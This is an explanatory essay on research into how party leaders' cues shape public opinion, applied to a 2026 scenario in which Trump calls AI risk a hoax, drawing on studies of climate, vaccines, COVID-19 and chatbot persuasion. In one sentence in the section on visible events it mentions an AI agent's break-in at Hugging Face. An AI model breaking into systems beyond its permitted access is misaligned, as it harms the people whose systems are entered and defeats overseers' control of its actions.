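Zaller's formula does not explain why supporters accept what a leader tells them. *Political Parties, Motivated Reasoning, and Public Opinion Formation* (Leeper and Slothuus, 2014) describes two long-standing answers. In the first, which the economist Anthony Downs inspired in 1957, voters use a party's position as a shortcut. A Republican who dislikes federal rules and has no time to read an audit bill can reason that Trump usually dislikes the same rules, so if he opposes this bill, it is probably a bad one. The voter is trying to reach the same opinion they would have reached by studying the bill.

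The second answer goes back to *The American Voter* (1960), by Angus Campbell and colleagues, who saw party support as an emotional attachment to a group. People with this attachment want their side to be right, and they agree with the leader to show that they belong. Leeper and Slothuus think both happen, depending on what a person wants from an opinion and how much effort they put into it.

Anyone who wants to win back Republicans after a dismissal needs to know whether they followed the president as a shortcut or out of loyalty. Telling them what an audit involves and costs should weaken the president's influence if they were using a shortcut, but make little difference if they were being loyal. Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information on party cue influence*, report two large experiments in which information about a policy weakened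 the influence of party cues, but thinking hard by itself did not. That favours the shortcut explanation, at least for people who get the information.

People who use a leader's position as a shortcut should also care why the leader took it. *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* (Robison 2021) identifies a limit on parties' influence when voters learn that their party adopted a policy because interest groups lobbied for it. A Republican who heard Trump's phone call to Jensen Huang might wonder whether the president was passing on a chipmaker's view.

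Opinion on the US budget deficit fits the loyalty explanation better. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the deficit an important problem when George W. Bush was running one, and less likely to under Barack Obama. Zaller notes that this reversal was largest among the best-informed people, who least need a shortcut. There was a severe recession in the four years between the two surveys, but that would not obviously make Democrats and Republicans switch positions.

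### Lenz on following a politician already chosen

A poll that finds Trump's supporters sceptical of AI risk cannot show whether they adopted that view from him or supported him because he shared it. Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012) addressed this problem with surveys that recorded people's opinions before and after a policy became prominent. He found that voters adopted the positions of a politician they already preferred much more often than they chose a politician for his positions. According to a university summary of the research, *Voters' choices based on performance, not policy* (2012), voters judged presidential candidates mainly on performance, even when a candidate's policies ran counter to their own views.

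For AI, the equivalent would be to interview the same Republicans in August and October 2026. Those who favoured audits in August and approved of Trump could resolve the disagreement by giving up on audits, which would mean they had followed him, or by keeping their view and thinking less of him, which would mean the issue had changed their opinion of the leader.

Lenz also found that people give little weight to these borrowed opinions when they vote. Zaller summarized the finding as "They parrot the party line, but do not vote it", and he admitted that this was awkward for his own book, which was all about such opinions. A Republican senator who supports an audit law might therefore lose fewer votes than a poll of Republicans would suggest. But Zaller also pointed out that Lenz studied only a few cases over short periods, and that party supporters may come to care about a borrowed opinion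 if they hold it for years.

### Backlash

The Receive-Accept-Sample formula cannot produce backlash. It multiplies the probability of hearing a message by the probability of accepting it, so its lowest possible result is zero, which describes an opponent who hears the president, rejects what he says and keeps the same opinion. Backlash requires some opponents to treat his position as a reason to take the opposite one. If an attentive opponent has a 90% chance of hearing the president and, after hearing him, a 2% chance of being persuaded and a 10% chance of moving toward the opposite view, the net change is 0.9 × (0.02 − 0.10), or about 7 percentage points away from him.

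Nicholson (2012), in *Polarizing Cues*, explains backlash against the other party's leader by the way people sort themselves and others into groups. In American politics the parties are the groups, and party leaders articulate what each group stands for. When the other side's leader endorses a policy, people may take the contrary position. Backlash can also come from a less emotional inference. A Democrat who has disagreed with Trump about most things may infer that a rule Trump hates is probably a good one. Backlash based on this inference should shrink once the Democrat learns what the rule does, but backlash based on a wish to keep one's distance from the other party should not.

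Backlash can occur without a Democratic leader saying anything. Adam Berinsky, who studied American opinion on wars from the Second World War to Iraq, argued that people can work out their side from the source alone. Caughey presents this as a revision of Zaller, who had relied on opposing messages from rival elites. Democratic voters turned against the Iraq war with little leadership from Democratic politicians, which Berinsky attributes to President Bush's support for the war. Good Authority, a politics site, also describes the account of the political scientist Gary Jacobson, who thinks Democrats first formed beliefs about the reasons for the war, then about the war, and only then about Bush. Either sequence would leave Democrats opposed to both the war and the president. Similarly, if a Democrat became more worried about AI in September 2026, that alone would not show whether they were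 reacting to the president or had changed their mind for other reasons.

The possible size of a backlash also depends on how many of the leader's opponents already support AI safety regulation. If 80% do, at most 20% can move towards it, so a poll may show a weak backlash only because few opponents were left to persuade.

### New issues and strong attitudes

A leader can change followers' opinions more on a new issue, because they have fewer existing considerations about it. The Republican with eight considerations about audits went from 75% to 60% in favour when the president added two against. If he had started with 80, 60 of them in favour, the same two would have lowered the figure only to 73%. People also find it hard to tell how an unfamiliar policy would affect them, or whether it is liberal or conservative. In an article for LSE (2019), researchers who had tested party cues gave the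 example of shifting a state's revenue between sales and income taxes. People tended to follow their party on such proposals, whichever side it took, but needed less guidance on abortion or unemployment benefits.

A leader can also divide people over an issue that was not previously partisan. In New Zealand, Prime Minister John Key campaigned to change the national flag in 2015 and 2016, and the Labour Party opposed him. *If They Say "Yes," We Say "No"* compares the attitudes of more than 6,700 people in 2013, before he proposed the change, with those they held in 2016, and attributes increased polarisation to the partisan cues. Unlike AI risk, however, a flag is a symbolic issue, and nobody expects to be harmed by it.

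AI safety regulation is not completely unfamiliar to people. Many conservatives distrust the word "regulation", so some Republicans could have opposed an audit law without hearing from Trump. If people follow their party in either direction, he could have raised Republican support for audits by giving the prime-time address his aides reportedly wanted.

People's existing attitudes can outweigh a cue. In the foreign policy study that Epicenter's *Elite Cues or Social Cues?* describes, people's general beliefs about military force and America's role in the world affected their answers far more than the views of leaders or fellow citizens did. Abortion is the clearest domestic example. Zaller cites work by Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, who followed 935 Americans from 1982 to 1997 and found that every one of them had an opinion on abortion in 1982, 1997 or both. Their views on abortion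 were almost as stable as their party loyalties. When the parties took opposite sides, women, who on average knew and cared more about the issue, were more likely to change their party than their view. But many Americans still have no firm view on AI.

Smaller groups, which political scientists call issue publics, may still care intensely about one part of the subject. Republicans fighting a data centre near their homes are a likely example. They can weigh the president's claim that data centres are an economic blessing against their own experience. He also lumps them together with people who fear extinction from AI, which could make them trust him less on both data centres and extinction risk.

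Researchers disagree about how far visible events limit leaders' influence. Enns argues that when casualties mount or unemployment changes, even slanted news sources have to reflect it, so everyone's information moves the same way. But Berinsky compared the effects of war deaths and partisan cues on support for wars, and Zaller reads Berinsky's results as largely supporting the explanation based on cues. If leaders can shape how people see a war in which their neighbours are dying, an AI agent's break-in at Hugging Face, which hurt nobody, was unlikely to settle many disagreements about AI risk. An accident with victims would better test whether events limit leaders' influence.

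Politicians may anticipate how voters will judge them later. The political scientist V. O. Key used "latent opinion" for the view that voters will hold, often at the next election, once a policy has had its effects and the other party has attacked it. Zaller's example is President John F. Kennedy, who believed in 1963 that voters would remove him from office if South Vietnam fell to communism, although polls at the time did not show such a strong commitment to preventing that. A senator deciding whether to repeat the claim that AI risk is a "hoax" must similarly guess how voters would remember it after a disaster.

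### Predictions for AI

Dobrzynska and Blais complain that researchers can fit the theory to the result afterwards, and their complaint applies to most of these ideas. The table lists what each idea implies about opinion after 14 September 2026 and which finding would count against it.

| Theory | Who should move, and which way | How soon | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reception and acceptance | Attentive Republicans, against regulation; attentive Democrats hardly at all | Within days, then partly fading unless the president repeats himself | Inattentive Republicans move as much as attentive ones |
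| Balance of messages | Attentive and inattentive people together, towards whichever side gains a larger share of the news | As coverage shifts, over weeks or months | Attentive people move while inattentive people with similar news sources do not |
| Shortcut | Republicans who know little about a proposal, against it | At once, fading as they learn what it does | Republicans who know the details follow the president just as closely |
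| Loyalty | Committed Republicans, whatever they know, towards the president's current position | At once, and again whenever he changes position | They keep their old view after he reverses his |
| Following a chosen politician | People who already approved of Trump in August, towards his view, with little effect on their vote | Once they learn where he stands | They keep their view of AI and lower their opinion of him |
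| Backlash | Democrats who know his position, towards regulation | Within days | Democrats shown his statement answer like Democrats who were not |
| Strong attitudes and events | Few people after the posts; both parties towards regulation after an accident with victims | Soon after the accident | People with firm views or direct experience of AI change sides after the posts |

A drop in support for AI regulation among attentive Republicans in late September would fit several of these theories. The White House Accord of 29 September, in which Trump accepted outside audits that companies agree to voluntarily, lets researchers distinguish some of them. Loyal Republicans who heard about it should have become more supportive of audits, even if they already knew what audits involve. Those who had rejected audits only because they knew nothing about them should also have become more supportive,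 but less so if they had since learned the details. Neither group had been given a reason to want compulsory audits, so a poll that asks only about "regulating AI" would miss the difference between them.

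## Experiments on leaders' cues about other issues

Donald Trump has taken both conservative and liberal positions on many issues, which lets researchers separate loyalty to him from agreement with his views. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Barber and Pope (2018) used his real statements to tell some people that he held a conservative position on a policy and others that he held a liberal one. A Republican with firm conservative principles should follow him only when he takes a conservative position, while a loyal Republican should follow him in both cases.

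Many Republicans followed Trump in both. Strong Republicans, people who approved of him and people who knew little about politics were among the most likely to do so. So were self-described conservatives, which led Barber and Pope to doubt that the label is a good guide to their principles.

The finding about people with little political knowledge is easy to misapply to AI, because everyone in the experiment read Trump's position. In Zaller's terms, the experiment measured whether people accept a message they have received, but not whether they would receive it outside the experiment.

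Barber and Pope (2023) repeated the experiment in *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* and got the same main result. Shortly before the 2018 midterm elections, 978 people rated how much they cared about 20 issues. After the election, they said whether they supported or opposed a policy on each one. Each question randomly mentioned a liberal position of Trump's, a conservative one or none. Barber and Pope scored support for the liberal side as 1, opposition as −1 and "don't know" as 0. The table shows how far the cue shifted the average Republican score, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

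| Position attributed to Trump | Republicans who cared "not at all" about the issue | Republicans who cared "very much" |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | +0.32 (0.17 to 0.46) | +0.22 (0.13 to 0.31) |
| Conservative | −0.06 (−0.20 to 0.08) | −0.18 (−0.27 to −0.10) |

A shift of 0.32 is equivalent to 16 in every 100 Republicans switching from opposing the liberal policy to supporting it. Republicans who cared more about an issue were somewhat harder to move in the liberal direction and easier to move in the conservative one. The intervals in each row overlap, though, so the evidence that Trump moved Republicans is stronger than the evidence that how much they cared about an issue changed how far he moved them.

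Opposition to federal rules is a familiar Republican position, so the "hoax" posts were closer to the conservative cue. If AI worked like the issues of 2018, the posts would have had little or no effect on Republicans who did not care about AI, but moved those who cared a lot by the equivalent of about 9 in 100 switching sides. The White House Accord, in which Trump accepted outside audits, was closer to the liberal cue, which moved Republicans further. One likely reason is that Republicans who already oppose a policy cannot be talked into opposing it. On these numbers, Trump could raise Republican support for AI safety regulation more by endorsing it than he could lower that support by mocking it. Barber and Pope warn that they cannot tell whether people were following Trump himself or the Republican Party, so another Republican president might have a similar influence.

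### When arguments point the other way

Respondents in these experiments learned where Trump stood and little else. Bullock (2011), in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate*, ran two experiments to test how people respond when they also learn what a policy would do. This information affected their attitudes at least as much as cues from party elites did, which fits Tappin and McKay's later finding that policy information weakens party cues. But Bullock notes that people rarely have even a little information about policies. Few voters in September 2026 could have said what an AI auditor would inspect or who would pay for the audit, and Bullock's result gives little reason to expect people who never learn such details to resist party cues.

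A leader might also make supporters less receptive to the other side's arguments. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested whether messages containing arguments and evidence became less persuasive when people also learned that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position. They used 48 messages on 24 policy issues.

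To illustrate what they were looking for with invented numbers, suppose 50% of Republicans support testing AI models before release. Hearing only a good argument for testing raises support to 56%, and hearing only that Trump opposes testing lowers it to 42%. Among Republicans who hear both, support should be 42% if Trump's opposition makes them ignore the argument, and 48% if the argument keeps its full effect.

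The results looked like the second case. Learning the leader's position "certainly did influence partisans' attitudes", as Rand put it in a 2023 announcement from MIT Sloan, but it did not make them discount arguments against that position. Rand explains in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?* that people treated the cue and the argument as separate pieces of evidence and combined them. The pattern held across issues, demographic groups and types of leader cue. In *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, Brailey and Kelly (2024) reproduced the main results, which also held up under several further checks. Because they were checking the original study's analysis, their work gives more confidence in the calculations than in how a new group of Americans would respond.

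This seems to conflict with Zaller's assumption that informed people resist messages that clash with their political leanings. It also suggests that Dario Amodei's essay could have persuaded Republicans about as well after the president's posts as before, if they read it. Their support for regulation could still have fallen overall, as it does from 50% to 48% in the example. Rand expects arguments to change minds "only a little bit at a time", and a leader with a large audience can easily have more effect than an essay that few people finish.

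This experiment presented the leaders' positions without the talking points that partisan media usually add, and without any comment on people who disagreed. In his posts, Trump accused people who disagreed with him of a conspiracy, which could do more damage than plain disagreement.

### Attacks on a source's credibility

The closest test of such an attack targeted a chatbot. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed an economic belief with ChatGPT in December 2025 and January 2026. "LLMs" are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Each participant held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that trade deficits shrink a nation's wealth. ChatGPT had three rounds of conversation to change the person's mind and was instructed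 to stay truthful.

Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw a blank screen. Another quarter read that AI models can be biased, in no particular direction, and that AI companies try to correct this. The other half read that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the party they opposed. Half of this last group also read about the possible political ties of OpenAI's Sam Altman and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party, either Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi.

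Without a warning, ChatGPT reduced agreement with the mistaken belief by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The stronger warning cut that reduction to 0.86 points, making ChatGPT 28% less persuasive (95% interval 16% to 40%). The milder warning made it 23% less persuasive. Complete reversals of opinion fell from 34.4% of participants to 22.1%. Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion more than the warning about bias in general, so the loss came from the suggestion that ChatGPT was on the other political side rather than from doubt about its accuracy.

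The transcripts give some idea of why. People who had read the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more, and DiGiuseppe and Robison found little sign that they had stopped paying attention or dismissed the chatbot. Similarly, a Republican who has heard that AI warnings are a Democratic scare tactic might read Amodei's essay closely to look for mistakes. That reader would be harder to persuade than one who had heard nothing, but could still find a good argument in the essay. Even after the stronger warning, ChatGPT kept more than two-thirds of its effect.

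Trump's attack could have had a weaker or stronger effect than the warning in the experiment. It could have been weaker because participants read the warning just before the conversation, whereas Jacob Coxon's posts had been circulating for six days before the president replied. Anyone Coxon had already alarmed would need to change their mind back. The warning was also presented as plain information, while the president is a partisan source whom many Democrats would disbelieve. The attack could have been stronger because treason is a far graver charge than skewing data. Doubts about motive could also matter more in the debate over extinction from AI, because ChatGPT was arguing for views that most economists share and there is no comparable agreement about the chance of extinction.

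Robison found in three experiments on parties and lobbying that attacking a leader's credibility can also weaken the leader. Advocates of AI rules could therefore reply to the president by pointing to chipmakers' interests, without disputing anything he said about robots.

### Trust in a regulator under the other party

Burnitt, Gars and Stalinski (2025), in *Politics of Food*, used a decision about orange trees to measure how much the public's belief in an agency's judgements depends on which president is in office. The same question would arise if Congress passed an AI safety law and a federal agency began to approve or reject models.

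The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allowed growers to spray citrus trees with antibiotics against a disease called citrus greening. It issued the policy during Trump's first administration and defended it in court under Biden, relying on the same scientific evidence both times, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it to either president. They recruited 5,566 Democrats. Two groups, each with 40% of the participants, read about the risks that opponents had raised and then the same scientific arguments from the agency that the practice was safe. One group read that this was the EPA under Trump and saw his photograph, while the other read that it was the EPA under Biden and saw his.

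In the Biden group, 28.6% wanted spraying to remain legal, compared with 21.1% in the Trump group, a difference of 7.5 percentage points. The Trump group also placed less trust in the agency's scientific evaluation. When participants could share a $1 bonus with a nonpartisan organisation that opposes the spraying, the Trump group gave away 39.4% of it and the Biden group 34.3%. The sums are tiny, but the donations make it less likely that people were only using the survey to express dislike of Trump.

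The text named the EPA for some participants and mentioned only the "relevant regulatory agency" for others, which made no detectable difference to the effect. People could therefore judge a new AI agency with no reputation of its own by the president's reputation from its first day. Making the agency formally independent may not help much. Burnitt and colleagues searched American television transcripts from 2009 to 2024 and found that when programmes mentioned a regulation by an executive agency, they also named a presidential administration within the same 15 seconds in 40% of cases, compared with 34% for independent agencies.

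The remaining 20% of participants read neither the opponents' concerns nor the agency's answer, and 46.9% of them wanted spraying to stay legal, according to an earlier version of the paper by Burnitt and colleagues. Reading about the risks together with an official reassurance thus cut support by 18 points even when the reassurance came from the participants' own side, more than twice the effect of switching presidents. An AI agency that discloses a danger and explains why it is under control may also leave people more worried, whoever is in office.

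How distrust of a regulator affects opinion about regulation depends on what the regulator says. The EPA was telling people that something was safe. If a federal office under Trump cleared a powerful AI model, Democrats might doubt the decision and want stricter rules. If an office under a Democratic president blocked a model, Republicans might suspect politics and want looser rules. The experiment cannot confirm the prediction about Republicans, because the researchers could not recruit enough of them. Democrats would also have Trump's dismissal of AI risk, in addition to his party, as a reason to doubt his administration's approval of an AI model. Participants in the experiment had no similar reason, because no president had called the danger of antibiotics a hoax.

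The effect of distrust was also limited. Three days later, in what looked like an unrelated survey about grocery shopping, the researchers offered participants an $8 gift card for orange juice and asked how much cash they would take instead. The average was $1.69 in the Trump group and $1.61 in the Biden group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People can doubt an official assurance about a product and still keep using it, and the same may be true of chatbots.

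### Who can correct a false claim

Party leaders may have the most influence when someone tries to correct a false claim about a risk. In *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* (2026), a preprint from August, American adults read about a vaccine that was new to them. Some read accurate information, some read misinformation, and others read the misinformation followed by a correction attributed to either Democratic or Republican leaders.

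The misinformation made people think the vaccine was more harmful, with no significant difference between the parties. The correction weakened that belief only when it came from leaders of the reader's own party, and did so about equally for Democrats and Republicans. The preprint concludes that the parties' differences over vaccines come more from what leaders have told their supporters over the years than from differences in how those supporters think.

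The results support the first half of that conclusion more directly than the second, since a single survey cannot reproduce years of messages. *Using Panel Data to Analyze Partisan Changes in Vaccine Opinions* also points out that Republican leaders sent inconsistent messages about vaccines, so theories of cue-taking do not fully explain why the parties' opinions diverged. An experiment can show that leaders can change opinion on a subject without showing that they did so in the past.

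The vaccine result seems to conflict with Tappin, Berinsky and Rand's finding that people listen to arguments their leader rejects, but the difference may lie in who delivers the argument. A Republican can consider an argument that Trump disagrees with, yet dismiss the same argument when a Democratic leader makes it. If so, Democratic leaders would do a poor job of convincing Republicans that the danger from AI is real, and Steve Bannon would do better.

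Politicians of either party may be the wrong people to deliver a message to the whole country. *Endorsements vs. information* reports experiments that researchers ran with health authorities during the COVID-19 pandemic. Partisan endorsers often lowered people's intentions to get vaccinated overall, and an endorsement from Trump polarized responses. Expert guidance and nonpartisan information often raised intentions and rarely divided people. Engineers with no party role might similarly build support for AI safety regulation without dividing people, although the president used his posts partly to deny that such neutral experts exist.

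### What carries over to AI

Respondents in an experiment have to read the message, so the experiment overstates the message's effect on Americans who scroll past political news. It may understate the effect on people who follow Trump closely, because they would see his posts several times, hear friends repeat them and watch commentators give reasons to agree with them.

Respondents who already know the leader's view cause a different error, an underestimate of the cue's effect. If learning Trump's opinion of AI risk lowers support for regulation among Republicans by 10 points, and 60% of Republicans in the control group have already heard it and adjusted, support in that group is already 6 points lower and the experiment finds an effect of only 4 points. DiGiuseppe and Robison had a mild form of this problem. Republicans who saw no warning were already more likely than Democrats to think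 ChatGPT was biased against their party, after a long run of complaints about "woke AI". Researchers may also make the reverse error and blame earlier exposure for a small result when the cue never had much effect.

In an experiment on Trump's criminal prosecution, a prosecutor's message slightly increased opposition to political retaliation, such as firing the prosecutor, among people who leaned Republican, according to PsyPost's *Elite rhetoric about Trump's prosecution had limited impact*. It had no such effect on strong Republicans or Trump loyalists. They may have been too attached to him to be moved, or they may have already heard similar messages, and it is hard to tell which.

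Tappin and Hewitt (2021), in *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, note that perhaps hundreds of experiments have found that party cues influence opinion, but that little is known about how long the influence lasts. They gave people party cues on five policy issues and asked for their opinions again three days later, when about half of the influence remained. If the decline continued at that rate, an 8-point effect would fall to 1 point after nine days, but it might instead level off after some initial forgetting. Presidents can also repeat their cues, as Trump did six times on the first day alone.

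Respondents also usually receive a single cue, or one cue and one argument, whereas Republicans in the autumn of 2026 received several conflicting cues. Barber and Pope cite Agadjanian (2020), in which conflicting information from within a party weakened the effect of its cues. An experiment that shows people only the "hoax" post therefore probably exaggerates the post's effect on a Republican who has also heard from Bannon.

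Finally, the leaders in most of these studies took a side on a policy, whereas Trump also denied that the danger exists. A Republican who learns that he opposes audits can still think AI is dangerous and look for another remedy, but one who believes AI risk is a hoax has no reason to want a remedy at all. Trump's denial, unlike a policy preference, can also be disproved. An AI accident with victims would make the word "hoax" much harder to defend, but it would not show that he was wrong to oppose audits.

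## Earlier cases in which leaders dismissed a risk

Experiments rarely follow anyone for more than a few days, and most record only what people say. Climate change and COVID-19 let researchers study longer periods and real behaviour. American politicians have called climate change a hoax for years, while pollsters have tracked the views of both parties' supporters. In Brazil, researchers used phone records to see what people did in the days after President Jair Bolsonaro played down the pandemic. Nobody assigned these messages at random, so it is again hard to know what would have happened without them.

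### How the climate gap opened

In 2001, 52% of Republicans and 72% of Democrats thought human pollution was doing more than natural changes to raise the Earth's temperature. By March 2026 the figures were 28% and 90%, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* The partisan gap had grown from 20 points to 62. Falling belief among Republicans accounts for 24 of the 42 added points and rising belief among Democrats for 18, so any explanation has to cover both parties.

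Donald Trump joined the dispute over climate change late. *From reflexivity to anti-reflexivity* recounts how Senator James Inhofe, a Republican who called global warming "the greatest hoax ever perpetrated on the American people", carried a snowball onto the Senate floor in 2015. Trump also once called climate change a hoax and blamed China for it, but USC's *How the oil industry and growing political divides turned climate change into a partisan issue* traces his party's position to well before him. In May 2026, 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans told Pew Research Center (2026) that human activity causes climate change, a gap of 54 points. Most of that gap predates Trump's presidency, since it was already at least 46 points in 2016, the year he was first elected.

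Between 2009 and 2016, an average of 49% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans told Gallup that they worried a great deal about climate change. Since Trump took office in 2017, the averages have been 69% and 11%. The large change among his opponents looks more like backlash than persuasion, although Democrats may also have been reacting to the weather or to their own leaders. The Republican average was already so low that it could not have fallen by more than 15 points.

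One poll even found Republicans moving away from Trump's position. Quartz's *Trump has been astonishingly successful at getting Republicans to believe in climate change* reports that the share of Republicans who believed in climate change rose from 49% to 64% in Monmouth University polls over about three years from 2015. If about 250 of the 802 people in the later poll were Republicans, the margin of error for the change would be around 9 points, so the 15-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance. But Monmouth asked about extreme weather and rising seas, which people can accept without blaming humans.

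People who dismiss a risk can also support some policies to address it. Pew Research Center found that 54% of Republicans support American participation in international efforts on climate change, more than twice the share who think humans are causing it. But the parties are 56 points apart on whether the federal government is doing too little about climate change. A Republican who agrees with Trump that AI takeover is a hoax might similarly support an agreement with China on AI but reject a new federal agency.

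### Whose words did Republicans respond to?

*Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) attributes the gap between Republican and Democratic voters on climate change to their use of party as a shortcut. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue that Republicans became doubtful because they heard Democratic politicians call for action and moved the other way, rather than because Republican leaders expressed doubt first.

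Researchers combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a quarterly measure of doubt about climate change from 2001 to 2014 and an annual measure that starts in 1986. They then used software to measure how much news coverage contained possible causes of that doubt, including cues from each party's politicians.

With both series, Merkley and Stecula could compare when politicians appeared in climate stories with when doubt about climate change rose. Suppose Democratic politicians appear in twice as many climate stories one spring as in the winter before, and Republican doubt rises that summer. This sequence could be a coincidence, but that would be less likely if it recurred over 14 years of quarterly readings. If doubt usually rose first, the politicians would more likely be responding to voters. Merkley and Stecula found that party cues, especially Democratic ones, were associated with changes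 in doubt, including among Republicans.

Timing alone cannot rule out a common cause. When Congress debates a climate bill, Democrats appear in the news more often, and Republicans also learn what the bill would cost them. Merkley and Stecula therefore added a survey experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The site's users are not a representative sample of Republicans. The quarterly series stops in 2014, so it does not cover any period in which a president called the danger a hoax.

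In an essay for the Breakthrough Institute, Merkley and Stecula write that conservatives mostly heard about the dangers of climate change from politicians they opposed, and that even the main conservative outlets were less one-sided than people assume. They see little evidence that the campaign by conservatives and industry to spread doubt reached the public directly. The institute's journal ran a debate on this claim. Even if they are right, the campaign could have influenced Republican politicians, who vote on climate laws.

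*Political Parties and Climate Change Skepticism* (Meyer, 2018) suggests that Republican governors make Republican residents more skeptical of global warming. The study compared states where a Republican had narrowly won the governorship with states where one had narrowly lost. Which party wins such a close election is nearly a matter of luck, so the two groups of states should otherwise be similar. Where the Republican won, Republican residents were about 11 to 16 percentage points less likely to believe in global warming, while Democrats' beliefs did not change.

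Meyer found that Republicans living under a new Democratic governor were the less doubtful group, which suggests that backlash was not the stronger force at state level. However, his comparison covers all the effects of having a governor from one party, and he did not isolate the effect of what governors said about the climate. The two studies can both be right if a statement from a Republican leader influences Republicans more than one from a Democrat does, but Democrats made more of the statements in national news.

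*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) compares two topics on which many conservatives reject the scientific consensus. News consumption was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubt about climate change, but it did not predict their views on evolution. General distrust of science therefore cannot fully explain their doubt about climate change. However, the news contained both Republican denial and Democratic advocacy, so conservatives may have been following the first or reacting against the second.

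The two explanations have different implications for Democrats who want AI safety regulation. If Meyer's result applies to AI, Republican voters' opinions depend mainly on what Republican officeholders say, and Democrats can campaign without greatly reducing Republican support. If Merkley and Stecula's result applies, a loud Democratic campaign could lower Republican support even if Trump never mentioned AI again. Democrats might then do better to let others lead, but a bill that no party campaigns for may never reach a vote. Most of the prominent warnings in September 2026 came from researchers and executives, so Trump may have set off some of this backlash himself by accusing Democrats of stoking the panic.

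Both explanations suggest that Republican messengers would be more persuasive. *Correcting misinformation about climate change* (Benegal and Scruggs, 2018) used a survey experiment to test corrections of false beliefs about what climate scientists think. The corrections worked best when they came from Republicans speaking against their party's interest. This agrees with the vaccine experiment in which people accepted corrections only from their own side's leaders.

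### Bolsonaro and social distancing in Brazil

The climate studies cover years in which many people spoke about the issue, whereas *More than Words* (Ajzenman, Cavalcanti and Da Mata, 2021) could examine particular days. In March 2020, while Brazil's state governments were closing schools and shops and asking people to stay at home, Bolsonaro called COVID-19 "just a little dose of flu" and a "media trick", the latter being another version of the conspiracy frame.

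Ajzenman and colleagues identified when Bolsonaro's message was most prominent by measuring how much of the front pages of four large newspapers covered it. They checked the result against Google searches and reactions on Twitter. Two events stood out. On 15 March, Bolsonaro joined a street demonstration, where he took selfies and bumped fists with supporters. On the evening of 24 March, in an address that every television and radio station had to broadcast, he said the country should return to normal.

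A technology company supplied anonymous location data from about 60 million phones. For each of 3,975 municipalities, the data showed the percentage of phones that stayed within 450 metres of home each day. The researchers classed a municipality as pro-government if Bolsonaro's share of the vote in the first round of the 2018 election was above the median for its state. Comparing municipalities within a state mattered because the states set most of the rules, and a stricter lockdown in a state where Bolsonaro was unpopular could otherwise have been mistaken for an effect of his words.

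In the ten days before the events, the difference between the two kinds of municipality hardly changed. From the day after, people in pro-government municipalities stayed at home less than people elsewhere, with a relative drop of 1.2 percentage points on the first day, 1.8 on the ninth and 1.2 on the tenth. A simpler comparison of all days before 15 March with all days from then on gave an average drop of 1.1 points (95% confidence interval roughly 0.4 to 1.9). There was no similar drop after presidential addresses in which Bolsonaro did not attack social distancing.

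These effects are small compared with the overall increase in staying home. The average share of phones staying near home rose from 25% in February to 53% in early April, so people in pro-government places were also staying home far more than before. But the two kinds of municipality differed by only 14 points in Bolsonaro's vote share, and many people in each had voted the other way. Ajzenman and colleagues estimated that each extra point of vote share went with a drop of about 0.08 points in the share staying home. If that held between a town with no Bolsonaro voters and one with only Bolsonaro voters, the difference would be about 8 points. This extrapolation is rough, but it gives a better idea of his possible influence on a supporter than the 1.1-point effect does.

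The effect's duration is less certain. It persisted for at least a week, but the second event came so soon after the first that the two periods overlap. When the researchers ignored the second event, the pattern held but was noisier. The data end on 14 April, three weeks after the address, so they cannot show whether Bolsonaro's supporters still behaved differently that summer.

The researchers also could not tell whether supporters had started going out or opponents had started staying in as a backlash. Which of these happened affects how many people died. Using a model of the epidemic, they calculated that an event like that of 15 March would lead to 9.2% more new infections overall after ten days. But the model assumes that opponents did not react, so the true figure would be lower if some became more careful.

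Other records support the view that at least some people went out more. In-store card spending rose in pro-government places, while online spending did not. The effect on staying at home was clear only in municipalities with a local television broadcaster or some Twitter activity, as one would expect if people had to receive the message first. Ajzenman, who was living in Brazil, recalled people going out "as if it was some sort of a political statement", in the American Economic Association's *Political leadership and anti-scientific messaging* (2023). Those people may have been expressing loyalty more than a judgement about the virus.

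The evidence on illness is weaker. The 2021 version reports more cases about six days after the events, but Brazil was testing few people and 95% of the daily readings were zero. When Ajzenman and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2023, their summary included the spending result but not the result on cases.

### Republicans and Democrats in the pandemic

Americans' behaviour also differed by party, but it is harder to connect to a particular statement. *Association of Republican partisanship with US citizens' mobility* (Barbalat and Franck, 2022) studied how much people moved around early in the pandemic. As governments tightened restrictions, people in more Republican places moved around more compared with people elsewhere, and the difference also grew with time. As deaths rose, people in Republican places moved around less.

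So the same communities appear to have taken the danger seriously while resisting the rules. If that is also true of AI, a serious accident could make Republicans more cautious about the technology, but a strict new law could still provoke resistance, even from those who had become cautious. However, Barbalat and Franck measured how Republican a place was, not what its residents had heard from Trump. Republican places are also more rural, so people there may have had further to travel and less reason to fear crowds.

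Trump, Republicans in Congress and conservative media gave much the same message about COVID-19. *The Partisan Impact on Local Government Dissemination of COVID-19 Information* describes a study of tweets by members of Congress in which researchers could identify the author's party 76% of the time from a single tweet about COVID-19. Republicans wrote more about China, business and reopening the economy, and Democrats wrote more about threats to health. *Conservative Media Use and COVID-19 Related Behavior* cites phone studies in which people in counties that had voted heavily for Trump kept less distance from others, a difference that grew over time. By then they had heard the message from all three sources, so comparing counties can't show which of them mattered.

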